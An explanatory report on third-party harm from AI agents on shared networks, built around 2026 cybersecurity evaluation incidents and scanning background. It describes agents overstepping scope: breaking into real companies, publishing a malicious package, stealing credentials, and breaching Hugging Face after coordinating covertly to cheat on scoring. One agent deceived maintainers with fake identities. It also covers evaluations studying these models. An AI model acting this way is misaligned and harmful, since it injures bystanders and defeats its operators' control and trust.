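# Collateral harm to third parties from AI agents run on shared networks

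## Shared networks, bystanders and the people who can be held responsible

An AI agent is an AI model with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that acts over many steps towards a task. People run agents on home broadband, university networks and rented cloud machines, all of which connect to other people's equipment. Collateral harm occurs when an agent's work affects that equipment, for example when the agent probes, enters or uses a system whose owner has no part in the work and never agreed to it. Such an owner, whether a person or an organisation, is a bystander.

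In a simple case from 2026, the AI company Anthropic tested an agent by having it try to break into a fictional company's practice server and retrieve a hidden string of text, an exercise known as capture-the-flag. When the agent could not reach the server, it scanned roughly 9,000 targets on the open internet and broke into one real company's application using basic, well-known methods. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the agent's instructions said it had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the test machines online, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment, knew. For most of the run, the agent treated the strangers' machines as part of the exercise. Near the end, it found that the machine it had entered was in a cloud account unconnected to the test, and it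 stopped.

### How a stranger's machine comes within reach

Every machine on the internet communicates from an IP address, a number that tells the network where to deliver data. One machine can offer several services at the same address, so each service has a port, a number between 0 and 65535. By convention, encrypted websites use port 443 and a common remote-login service uses port 22. Scanning means sending messages to many addresses or ports to learn which systems answer and what they run. An address does not show whether its owner has agreed to be contacted. The scope is the set of systems that an operator has permission to let the agent contact, and the network does not enforce it unless someone configures it to.

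A local network joins the machines in one home, office or campus. *Address Allocation for Private Internets* (Rekhter, Moskowitz and colleagues, 1996) described three blocks of addresses reserved for use inside such networks, including the ones beginning 192.168 that are common on home equipment. Its purpose was to save scarce addresses, and it states that it does not discuss security. Machines with these private addresses can talk to everything else on the local network, while outsiders have no direct route to them. The router connects the local network to the internet, and an agent on a home laptop is already on the inside of it. The agent may be able to reach a flatmate's storage drive or the landlord's camera with a single message, and the owners may have set no password because they thought of the network as private.

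The router also lets a whole household share one public address. Many internet providers put unrelated households behind the same address too, usually without the households' knowledge. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed put the number of users behind one address at hundreds or even thousands. Using traffic data from Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects many websites, they found that its customers slowed or capped traffic from these shared addresses three times as often as traffic from others, although the median share of automated traffic was nearly the same (4.8%, against 4.7% elsewhere). They think the likely reason is that many people's ordinary requests add up and exceed a limit meant for one person. The bystanders affected by an agent can therefore include both the owners of the machines it contacts and the people who share its address, who lose access to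 a website when the site's owner blocks the address to stop the agent.

A cloud company rents out portions of its machines. A cloud account covers one customer's virtual machines, stored data and passwords, and the bill for them. Unrelated customers often run on the same physical hardware, and the provider uses technical barriers, known as tenant isolation, to separate them.

A sandbox is an enclosure for software that might misbehave. It can restrict files, programs and network connections, but each restriction is separate, so a sandbox that protects the computer's files may still allow unrestricted internet access. In Anthropic's test, the line in the prompt about having no internet access was false, and it could not block connections itself. An outbound control is a limit, enforced by the network, on which outside addresses a machine may contact. A working one would have stopped the scan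 regardless of the prompt.

### Five degrees of contact

An agent can have more or less contact with a bystander's system, and the teams that respond to computer break-ins already classify events in a similar way. TF-CSIRT's *Reference Security Incident Taxonomy Task Force* records that European response teams concluded in 2017 that they urgently needed a shared classification, and a working group began to produce one. CERT.at's *Events Taxonomy*, the version used by an Austrian response team, has separate classes for gathering information, attempting an intrusion, succeeding in one, using resources without authority, and gaining access to information or altering it, which correspond closely to five degrees of contact between an agent and a bystander's system.

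Scanning is the least serious form of harm. The taxonomy classifies it as information gathering, though the definition of that category includes the word "attacks". Anthropic reported a break-in at one of the roughly 9,000 targets in the opening case.

The next category is testing a login or a flaw, for example by guessing a password or sending input that will reveal whether a known weakness is present. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data*, reported that the research group Transluce found the agents had probed data providers for flaws during routine tasks, though nobody had asked for a security test. An attempt belongs in this category even if it fails. As a rule of thumb, Trusted Introducer's *Incident Classification Taxonomy* treats an intrusion as the result of a successful attempt.

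The third degree is entering, as the agent in the opening case did when it got into the company's application. It can be hard to tell whether an agent's access belongs in this category. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to non-public files on a health statistics portal, after finding a way round repeated refusals. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that archived copies of the site's code directed visitors to an entry point that required no login. If so, the agent may have gone where the site directed it. Neither side has released the agent's activity logs, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

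Using a system's resources is the fourth degree. Fortune (2026), citing a group of independent researchers, reported that OpenAI agents had left messages for one another for about two months on DseWiki, a German-language wiki about programming that had few active users. Anyone may edit the wiki, so the agents did not need to break in. An agent can therefore reach one degree without having reached the one below it.

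The fifth harm is copying or changing data. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents took passwords and other credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic judged this the most serious impact it had found.

The harm depends on the degree of intrusion, which determines what the bystander has to do afterward. A scan may leave only log entries. After a login attempt, somebody has to check whether it worked. After an entry, the owner can no longer trust the machine and may have to rebuild it and replace every password it held. Once data have been copied, nobody can take them back, and if the data are personal, the people they describe become bystanders too.

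Blame depends partly on how many chances the people in charge of an agent had to stop it. A mistyped address is enough to send a scan to a stranger. Guessing a password at the stranger's login page, getting in and reading a database takes a series of actions against one target, and each gives those people another chance to notice and intervene. More harm does not always mean more blame, however. A scan might crash a fragile device and cause serious harm with little fault, while an agent that enters a system and leaves without altering anything does less damage but is harder to excuse.

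### The parties and what each controls

Five parties can bear some responsibility for what an agent does to a bystander, and the bystander is one of them.

| Party | Who this is | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person or organisation that starts the agent | The task and its wording, the scope, the agent's tools and network access, monitoring, the decision to stop |
| Developer | The organisation that trained the model | Training, the safeguards supplied with the model, warnings about known behaviour |
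| Evaluator | A contractor or public body that builds or runs tests | The practice targets, the test machines and their network settings, the test records |
| Network host | A household account holder, university, internet provider or cloud company | Separation between users, limits on outgoing traffic, the acceptable-use policy (the contract terms on what users may do), records of who used which address, disconnection |
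| Bystander | The owner of the affected system | What the system exposes to the internet, its passwords and updates, its own logs |

One organisation can hold several of these positions. In the opening case, Anthropic was both developer and operator, and Irregular was the evaluator. As developer, Anthropic had chosen to run the models without the misuse filters and monitoring that accompany its released products, in order to measure what the models could do. Anthropic later described this as standard for cybersecurity evaluations. It also said that the usual safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. If so, preventing harm depended heavily on the containment that replaced them. Public bodies run such tests as well. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports on British tests that involved real external systems and agents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

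The European Union's AI Act names some of these positions, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, applies its terms to each case. The deployer uses a system under its own authority, the provider develops it and puts it on the market or into service, and an upstream provider supplies the component that failed or through which the harm came. Under the study's coding rules, a company that tests its own model before release is both deployer and provider, while an outside researcher who tests a model already on the market is a deployer. A person using an AI system privately gets a separate code. None of the three positions comfortably fits a university whose network carried the traffic, which is a real gap for incidents on shared networks.

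A developer can monitor and cut off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can do neither once someone has downloaded the model and started it in a student bedroom. The developer's influence is then limited to how it trained the model and what it told people about it.

Bystanders do sometimes leave their own systems open. In one 2026 incident, an OpenAI agent reached an asset belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and that customer had left an entry point through which anyone on the internet could run code, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Austrian taxonomy sensibly classes exposed services of this kind separately from intrusions. An exposed service is a fault its owner could have fixed, and it can affect how much of the resulting loss the owner should bear, but it is not evidence that the owner agreed to the access.

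### Senses of responsibility

People who argue over such incidents often mean different things by "responsible". Someone is causally responsible if their act or omission made a difference to the outcome, and morally responsible if it is fair to blame them. They are legally responsible if a court or regulator can penalize them or order them to pay under local rules. Someone is often responsible in one sense but not another. The owner of an exposed application, for example, helped to cause the break-in and may deserve mild criticism for it, but may have broken no law.

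The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions for moral responsibility that most accounts share. The person must have had some causal control over the outcome, been able to know and consider the possible consequences, and been free to act otherwise. The second condition matters most in the opening case, because neither company knew that the test machines were online. But ignorance is a weaker excuse when people could easily have found out, and Anthropic itself listed checks that could have revealed the problem, such as testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the test.

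What people ought to know also changes over time. The encyclopedia describes the case of a programmer who released an experimental worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, which spread far faster than he had expected. Worms were new then, and one could fairly ask whether he had been negligent. Nobody would accept ignorance as an excuse today. What operators are expected to know about agents has changed in a similar way, and rather quickly. An operator who connects an agent to an open network after the disclosures of 2026 will struggle to claim that they did not expect harm.

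Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that as people lose direct control over what machines do, it becomes less reasonable to hold them responsible, which leaves a "responsibility gap". *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) applies this concern to agents. We usually hold the operator of a simple tool responsible, but an autonomous system may have no human operator, and responsibility can then spread so thinly that it loses its force. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) adds that people tend to treat an agent's owner as responsible even though the agent does not reliably behave as if it answered to that owner. The argument is weaker for an experiment on a shared network than for an agent that nobody owns, because somebody started the experiment. That person could not choose each of the agent's steps but could choose which addresses it was able to reach, and the harm to bystanders depends mostly on that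 choice.

Responsibility can mean a duty to prevent harm by setting the scope, closing off the network and keeping watch. It can also mean a duty to answer for harm that has already happened and repair it, by telling the bystander, deleting copied data, helping with the clean-up and perhaps paying for it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's list of the senses of responsibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses, covers both, since it separates the responsibility that comes with a role from liability for an outcome. When Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", it took on a duty to prevent harm, but it did not say how blame or cost should be divided between itself and its contractor.

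The duty to prevent harm and the duty to repair it can fall on different parties. A network host may be well placed to block a scan but have little to do with compensating anyone. The operator holds the transcript, so only the operator may be able to tell a bystander exactly what the agent did. That matters when bystanders don't detect the activity themselves, as was the case for the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published.

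Several parties can be responsible at once, and one party's share does not cancel another's. Philosophers call the difficulty of assigning responsibility in such cases the problem of many hands. The standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and the investigators Leveson and Turner found it hard to blame any single person. That does not mean nobody was to blame, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it is hard in practice to identify who should answer for the harm and make amends.

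A bystander trying to find who is responsible starts with a log. The log shows an IP address, which identifies an internet provider or a cloud company. Only that company can connect the address to a customer, and if many customers share the address, it may also need the port and the exact time. The customer may be a university or a parent who pays for the broadband, while the agent's operator is someone using their connection. The bystander therefore tends to reach first a party that may have known nothing about the agent.

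## Tests in 2026 whose agents reached outside systems

The best-documented cases of agents reaching third parties come from cybersecurity tests, because the organisations that ran them kept transcripts and later published much of what they found. The agents gained outside access in different ways. Anthropic and its contractor unknowingly left a connection open, while Britain's AI Security Institute opened one on purpose. OpenAI closed its test machines off from the internet, but its agents broke out.

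### Connections left open by mistake

The scan of 9,000 targets was part of one of three incidents that Anthropic found in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, all in an environment built by Irregular, the models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The prompts for the six runs described the exercise as a simulation, contained the same false line about internet access and set no limit on where the agent could look for the hidden string.

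Four of the six runs hit the same company because its name matched that of a fictional firm in the test. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, engineers invented the medium-sized firm to test whether a model could help a malicious employee access its database. They normally check that an invented name does not belong to anyone, but the check missed a real, little-known domain with this name.

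Claude Opus 4.7, the model in these four runs, had trouble getting into its practice target, then came across the real firm's web application and attacked that. In the run that Anthropic later studied most closely, the agent downloaded the email addresses of the application's users, 433 people by its own count, collected chat histories and deleted one user's account. It stopped when the application no longer responded. The users had no link with the test other than their accounts on the application.

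Other companies' models attacked the same domain. Irregular wrote that the incident involved a few of its customers, and that one model also reached a different site with a similar name. Opus 4.7 found accounts inside the application that other test agents appeared to have created. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had exploited a real website whose domain matched a fictional target of Irregular's, then found and used credentials to operate the site. The model's instructions, like Claude's, had ruled out internet access. Irregular found no effect beyond the site's own data. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* cites a report in The Verge that a wider industry review found similar incidents involving Meta's models, though not necessarily of the same kind or severity.

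Irregular traces its customers' disclosures to a single scenario. That account fits the name clash that misled the agent, but Anthropic's other incidents came from different scenarios in the same environment and involved no shared name. The wider fault was the open connection to outside systems, since a better name check would have protected only one company.

In one of those other scenarios, Claude Mythos 5 read a document in which a fictional company told its staff to install a software package that did not exist. The agent decided to publish a package of that name, containing hidden code, on PyPI, the public registry that most Python software comes from. It spent most of the session trying to register. It looked for a phone number so that it could open an email account, and for money to pay for the number, before it found another way to register.

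PyPI's security systems removed the package in under an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that deliberately install new packages to check them for malware. That was lucky, because the agent had no control over who would install a package from a public registry. One firm's scanner still leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to get into the live database of a firm it had no prior information about. An operator who thinks of scope as a list of machines to attack will miss this kind of harm, which falls on whoever uses what the agent publishes.

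In the run with the 9,000-target scan, an unreleased research model was still working on its practice target when the target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The agent looked for it by scanning the surrounding addresses, and mistook the machines that responded, which belonged to unrelated third parties, for other contestants' practice targets. It tried to get into several and succeeded with one, where it downloaded files and installed a script for controlling the machine remotely.

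In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own practice target by giving it a network address that another machine was already using. The agent recognised that it could no longer do the task and tried to end the run, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the software that ran the test. The agent tried to give up seven more times. During the run, it also found a route to the internet and entered a third party's machine, where it gained administrator access, changed settings to make the machine easier to reach, and read one person's personal information.

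Anthropic is less concerned about this model's behaviour than about the other models', largely because the agent kept trying to stop. The third party still suffered an intrusion, as in the other cases, and a working exit command might have prevented it.

Such incidents are rare as a share of all tests. Irregular puts them at fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's six July runs amount to about 1 in 23,500. These low rates are not very reassuring, because developers run very many of these tests and the rate must be higher among runs where the connection was open and the agent was stuck. When Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts of all kinds, it found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

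### How the agents read the signs

These models write out their reasoning before each action, and Anthropic at first relied on that reasoning to explain what had happened. Its first explanation was that the agents attacked real systems because they mistook them for parts of the exercise. Models do not always write down what drives their choices, so for its September assessment Anthropic also used resampling, which meant restarting the models from chosen points in the transcripts, changing the evidence they saw and counting how often they did the same thing again.

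It covered the three July incidents, and the models reacted quite differently:

| Model | How it described its target | Effect of making the target look more real | Effect of an explicit statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Almost none: it acted against the target in 67% of reruns, against 69% before | A note from the operator forbidding access stopped it every time |
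| Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | It admitted more often that the target might be real, but acted about as often | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped every upload by the original route |
| Internal research model | Part of a sealed copy of the internet | It stopped in 5.5% of reruns when it saw a real company's name, and in none when the name was invented | It stopped every time when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real |

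Asked in the middle of the run, Opus 4.7 said 89% of the time that the company it was attacking was real, and 75% of the time that it had permission. It had inferred the permission from the shared name and from being able to reach the site from the exercise network. When the researchers asked who had granted it, the model always conceded that nobody had. Adding a notice to the site that access was not permitted reduced the share of reruns in which the model took any action against it to 23%, and nearly all of those were limited to reading. The model's mistake was about the scope of the exercise, and its operator could have corrected it in a sentence.

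Mythos 5's conduct is harder to excuse. Early in its run it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its steps. It was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm when told that no operator would read the answer (27%, against 13%).

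Reminding Mythos 5 of the scope worked only briefly. A message telling it to stay within the named systems stopped it 90% of the time when the message came immediately before its next step, but 40% of the time when the model had taken three turns since the message. This suggests that stating the scope once, at the start of a run of thousands of steps, may not be enough.

The research model looked best in July because it recognised a real company and stopped unprompted. Anthropic cautiously suggested then that more advanced models might respond more appropriately, but the reruns weakened that suggestion. When restarted from the point where it had stopped, the model stopped again within ten actions only about one time in eighteen. However, when the researchers told it that it could end a broken task without penalty, it gave up within four turns of losing its target in every rerun.

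Anthropic did not resample the January incident, but it questioned the early Opus 4.6 at various points in the transcript. The model answered either that the machines had been built for the exercise (79%) or that they were real systems taking part in it (21%). It never answered that they belonged to unrelated third parties, and its notes never described the internet as simulated. An agent can evidently attack a third party without believing that the internet is simulated, as long as it assumes that any system it can reach is a permitted target.

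These percentages are rough. Each rerun starts from a transcript already full of hostile steps, which makes further hostile steps more likely, and Anthropic used other language models to grade most of the results. The differences between conditions are more reliable than any single rate.

### A connection opened on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had agents try to break into a cyber range, which is a simulated network built for practice. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it deliberately gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

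Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in AISI's 43 runs of the model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in 35 runs, or about 0.4 and 0.06 actions per run. Comparing the share of runs with an out-of-bounds action is fairer, because a single Mythos 5 agent produced much of the total. Nine of Mythos 5's runs (21%) included such an action, compared with one of Sol's (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs between them.

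Even these rates are hard to interpret because the runs were not independent. One agent publicly offered to collaborate with others on the same challenge and posted instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. OpenAI reports that Sol likewise used an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view. Sol also opened accounts with outside providers and put a server carrying attack code on the public internet. The code was meant for the practice network, the set-up did not work, and OpenAI knows of no outside system that contacted the server.

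In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who quotes AISI's technical report at length, the agent searched the web for words related to the exercise and found a project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the challenge. It proposed a change to the code, wrote to the project's two maintainers under invented names and used a second account to vouch for the change. When somebody warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it, then planned to have the second account support the denial a few minutes later so that the support would look independent. A maintainer refused the code.

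AISI found no resulting real-world harm, which is true in that the code never got into the project, but the incident still burdened others. The maintainers had to deal with a persistent fraud, and GitHub, which hosted the project, had to help clean up and notify users. A member of the public who was suspicious opened the code in an isolated machine to examine it, and the agent briefly had access to that machine. AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

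According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could and could not use the internet. In a number of runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to think that the task had no solution within bounds. Faulty instructions cannot be the whole explanation, since agents in other runs misbehaved despite having the right ones.

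Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given open access and disabled filters. AISI wrote that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and had not revisited the decision quickly enough. Its choice to run this test without fine-grained network controls is harder to defend because it already used them in all its other evaluations.

An agent with permitted access can also affect bystanders without breaking into anything. AISI says GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' activity had violated its terms of service, and OpenAI reports that Sol tried to get around request limits. The task required neither of Sol's two actions. AISI no longer treats internet access as the default and now requires an active justification for it.

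### Isolation that failed

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, using machines with no direct internet access to contain them. The agents could obtain software only through an internal service, but they exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet. Over the following days, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs of trouble.

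Hugging Face did not know who the intruder was when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and found no tampering with its public models and datasets. In a later technical report, OpenAI counted 41 Hugging Face servers on which its agents had run their own commands. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They also altered a private repository and proposed a change to the company's code, but nobody merged it.

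The agents copied private files for a separate hacking test called CyberGym, including a 731-megabyte file from a Hugging Face user's account. They uploaded some of the private data they had collected, in some cases encrypted, to public pages on Hugging Face. This exposed stolen data to the public, and anyone may have copied it before the pages came down.

The agents reached Hugging Face through other third parties. They used login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet, and they worked from a Modal customer's exposed application, which they had taken over. In its July update, OpenAI (2026) also listed four accounts on four other services. The agents had relayed traffic through one, stored data in another, and only read from the remaining two. Someone whose account is used this way may lose no data and still become a suspect, because the account appears in the victim's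 logs. This nearly happened to the holder of the storage account, which Hugging Face's investigators had found before anyone at OpenAI told them whose agents were responsible.

Hugging Face had to close the flaws, rebuild machines, replace credentials, bring in outside forensic specialists and ask its users to replace their own access tokens. It worked through more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the attack, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said of OpenAI that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

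Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt works for the research group Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 joined the attack. They realised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat on the test and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

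Many of these agents had tasks they could not solve. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Many agents had already obtained an answer by cheating, but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scoring, and less to steal solutions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the program the company used did not check how agents got their answers.

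### Operational failure or misaligned behaviour

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making models act as their developers intend). It argued that the models had done what the exercise asked while holding a false belief that the prompt had given them. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. It instead attributed the incidents to reasoning biased in favour of continuing and to recklessness about harm.

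The choice of explanation affects who is accountable to the bystander. An operational failure suggests that the operator and the evaluator are responsible, because they set up the test, while misaligned behaviour suggests that the developer is responsible, because it trained the model.

The operational explanation has considerable support. Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the test machines had been cut off as intended. Faulty tasks, which people set and could have checked, also come up repeatedly. Agents went astray after a target expired or became unreachable, after an exit command failed, after a prompt wrongly suggested that no legitimate solution existed, and on tasks that no model had ever solved.

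Operators also had simple precautions that they did not use. A plain note about permission stopped Opus 4.7. After its own incident, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software used in its released products, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

But a faulty test does not explain why models behave so differently under the same conditions. Anthropic built a simulated version of its incidents in which models could solve the task only by going out of bounds. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. The absolute rates probably overstate the danger, because the program running the simulation tried to provoke misbehaviour and because some models correctly dismissed the setting as fake. However, the setting was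 the same for all the models, and the gap between them is still large.

The false-belief argument is weakest for the tests other than Anthropic's. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that it was an unrelated company, and one of them noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". In AISI's test, it is unclear how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Whatever it believed, an open connection cannot explain the invented identities.

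Developers made choices that contributed to this behaviour, long before anyone connected a machine to the wrong network and without any say from evaluators. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with practice tasks designed to teach it to accept failure and respect limits, and one without. Staff found the version without them much more usable, and it did only slightly worse on alignment tests, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the practice tasks a mistake. OpenAI's training had rewarded models for probing systems that were off limits, and the probing increased as training went on.

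The two explanations are better read as covering different parts of the same incident. An operational failure explains how Opus 4.7 came across a stranger's website, but not why it went on to delete a user's account in an application it had described as real. The developer bears more responsibility the further an agent goes after clear signs that a system is real, and the operator is still responsible for making the first contact possible. At OpenAI, the model also played a large part in the first contact because the agents got out of the test environment on their own, although the company had given them a test full of tasks that no model had solved.

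The choice between the operational and alignment explanations matters more to a bystander when more organisations were involved. Hugging Face could hold OpenAI responsible under either explanation, since OpenAI had trained the models, run the test and built the isolation. In the Irregular cases, a contractor and its customers share the blame under the operational explanation, but only the customers are to blame under the alignment explanation. Responsibility is hardest to assign in the case of the maintainer whom the AISI agent tried to deceive, because a public body had opened the connection and disabled the filters, while a private company that was not running the test had trained the model that lied.

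## What network scans do to the systems scanned

Anthropic's research model only scanned nearly all of the roughly 9,000 targets it contacted, and tried to break into just a few. Two decades of evidence mostly support calling such scans harmless to ordinary machines on the public internet, but not to old industrial equipment, some printers and other devices that react badly to unexpected messages.

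### How a scan works

The simplest way to scan addresses is to count upwards, but that sends a burst of traffic to one network after another. ZMap, a free scanning program from the University of Michigan, visits addresses in a shuffled order instead. Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman (2013) describe in *ZMap* how it does this without storing a list. IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, has 2³² addresses, each of which can be treated as a number. The program multiplies the current number by a fixed constant, divides by the prime 2³² + 15 and keeps the remainder as the next number. With a suitable constant, the sequence passes through every possible remainder except zero before it repeats. For example, the prime 7 and the constant 3 produce the sequence 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again.

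The scanner sends each address a probe, usually a SYN packet, which asks the computer there to open a connection on a given port. A machine accepts if it runs a service on that port and normally refuses if it doesn't. Most probes get no reply, because no machine is at the address or a firewall discards the packet. The first reply shows whether the port is open, so the scanner doesn't need to complete the connection. ZMap keeps no record of which addresses it has contacted. Instead, it puts a code in each probe, computed from the target's address and a secret key, and checks replies against that code to rule out stray traffic.

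An open port shows only that something answered. To identify the service, the scanner has to complete a connection and send a message that the service might recognize, such as a request for a web page. The answer often includes the name and version of the software. Port numbers alone do not reliably identify services. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that only 3% of services using the web's basic protocol run on port 80, the port assigned to it. The messages used for identification are longer and more varied than the first probe, so they can disrupt a fragile device in more ways.

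### Speed and load

The time a scan takes is the number of addresses, multiplied by the number of ports, divided by the number of probes per second.

| Scan of one port | Probes | Probes per second | Time to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home network | 254 | 100 | 2.5 seconds |
| Campus block | 65,534 | 100 | About 11 minutes |
| Public IPv4 internet, ZMap in 2013 | About 3.7 billion | About 1.4 million | 44 minutes |

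The Michigan team got the last result with an entry-level server and a standard office connection. At 100 probes a second, the same scan would take about 14 months. Sending one probe to each of 9,000 targets at that rate would take a minute and a half, so an operator who checked on an agent every few minutes could easily miss the whole scan.

A scanner's total speed is a poor guide to the load it puts on any one network. Durumeric and colleagues calculated that a block of 256 addresses receives one packet about every 10.6 seconds during ZMap's full-speed scan, because ZMap shuffles the order of addresses, which spreads the traffic out. The home scan in the table is 14,000 times slower overall, but it sends all of its 100 packets a second to a network of about the same size, which is roughly a thousand times the load. Modern equipment can cope with either, but an old controller might not.

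### The traffic that is already there

Researchers measure scanning with network telescopes, which are blocks of public addresses that few or no machines use. Nobody has a reason to contact an unused address, so most of what arrives is scanning. *Have you SYN me?* (Griffioen, Koursiounis and colleagues, 2024) reports that SYN scans make up 98% of unsolicited traffic in TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections. The telescope used in the study received 11 million scanning packets a day in 2015 and 345 million in 2024. It averaged about 71,500 addresses, so the 2024 figure is around three packets a minute for each address.

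A working machine probably attracts more scan traffic. Censys, a company that grew out of the Michigan research, scans the public internet continuously and sells the results. In *Censys*, Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025) cite an average of 20 probes a minute at decoy machines run by another security firm, and estimate that Censys sends 1–2% of the scan traffic a cloud machine receives. *Analyzing Unsolicited Internet Traffic* (2026) examined a million connection records and found the traffic highly structured and far from random.

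A small group of scanners sends most scanning traffic. *Aggressive Internet-Wide Scanners* (Anand, Dainotti and colleagues, 2023) counts a source as aggressive if it contacted at least a tenth of the roughly 500,000 addresses in a network telescope, a set of unused addresses monitored for incoming traffic. In 2022, about 155,000 of the 57 million sources that reached the telescope were aggressive, and they sent 65% of the packets. At Merit, an academic internet provider with more than a million users, these scanners accounted for 1.1% to 5.85% of the packets at three core routers on the days studied, and briefly for as much as 12% at one monitoring point. Their share on the University of Colorado's network was just under 0.1%.

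The daily averages don't justify Anand and colleagues' comparison of the combined effect to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a network until it stops working. They are based on packet counts, and a probe is a very small packet. The highest shares also came at weekends, when people used the network less, and much of Merit's video traffic never crossed the routers measured. Even so, the provider had to carry a lot of traffic that its users had not asked for. Scanners who openly state their purpose sent about 60% of the aggressive scanners' packets at the three routers on the one day for which the researchers give separate figures.

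### Damage to machines

Documented damage is rare, and the most serious cases involve industrial equipment. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005) describes two accidents during ping sweeps, which only check whether there is a machine at each address on a network. In one, the controller of a nine-foot robot arm was on standby when the sweep began, and the arm swung about 180 degrees. The person in the room happened to be out of reach. In the other, a system that controlled production at a chip factory froze during a sweep to inventory the network, ruining $50,000 worth of silicon wafers.

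Duggan also describes consultants who were testing the security of a gas utility's office network and strayed into a part connected to the pipeline controls. The controls locked up, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours. Scanning may not have been the cause, because the consultants were doing a broader penetration test, an authorised attempt to find ways into a system.

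These accounts are short and more than twenty years old, and they don't identify the equipment, so they don't show how common such failures are now. The explanation for them is still plausible. According to Duggan, industrial controllers stay in service far longer than office computers, have slow processors and often run on slow networks. Their software may also contain faults that appear only when a scan sends it an unexpected message. Sandia National Laboratories' *Guide for Cyber Assessment of Industrial Control Systems Field Devices* (2017) gives a similar warning about common test procedures. *PLC Cycle Time Influences (Update A)* (2019), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that heavy traffic of any kind can also disturb the timing of some controllers from five manufacturers.

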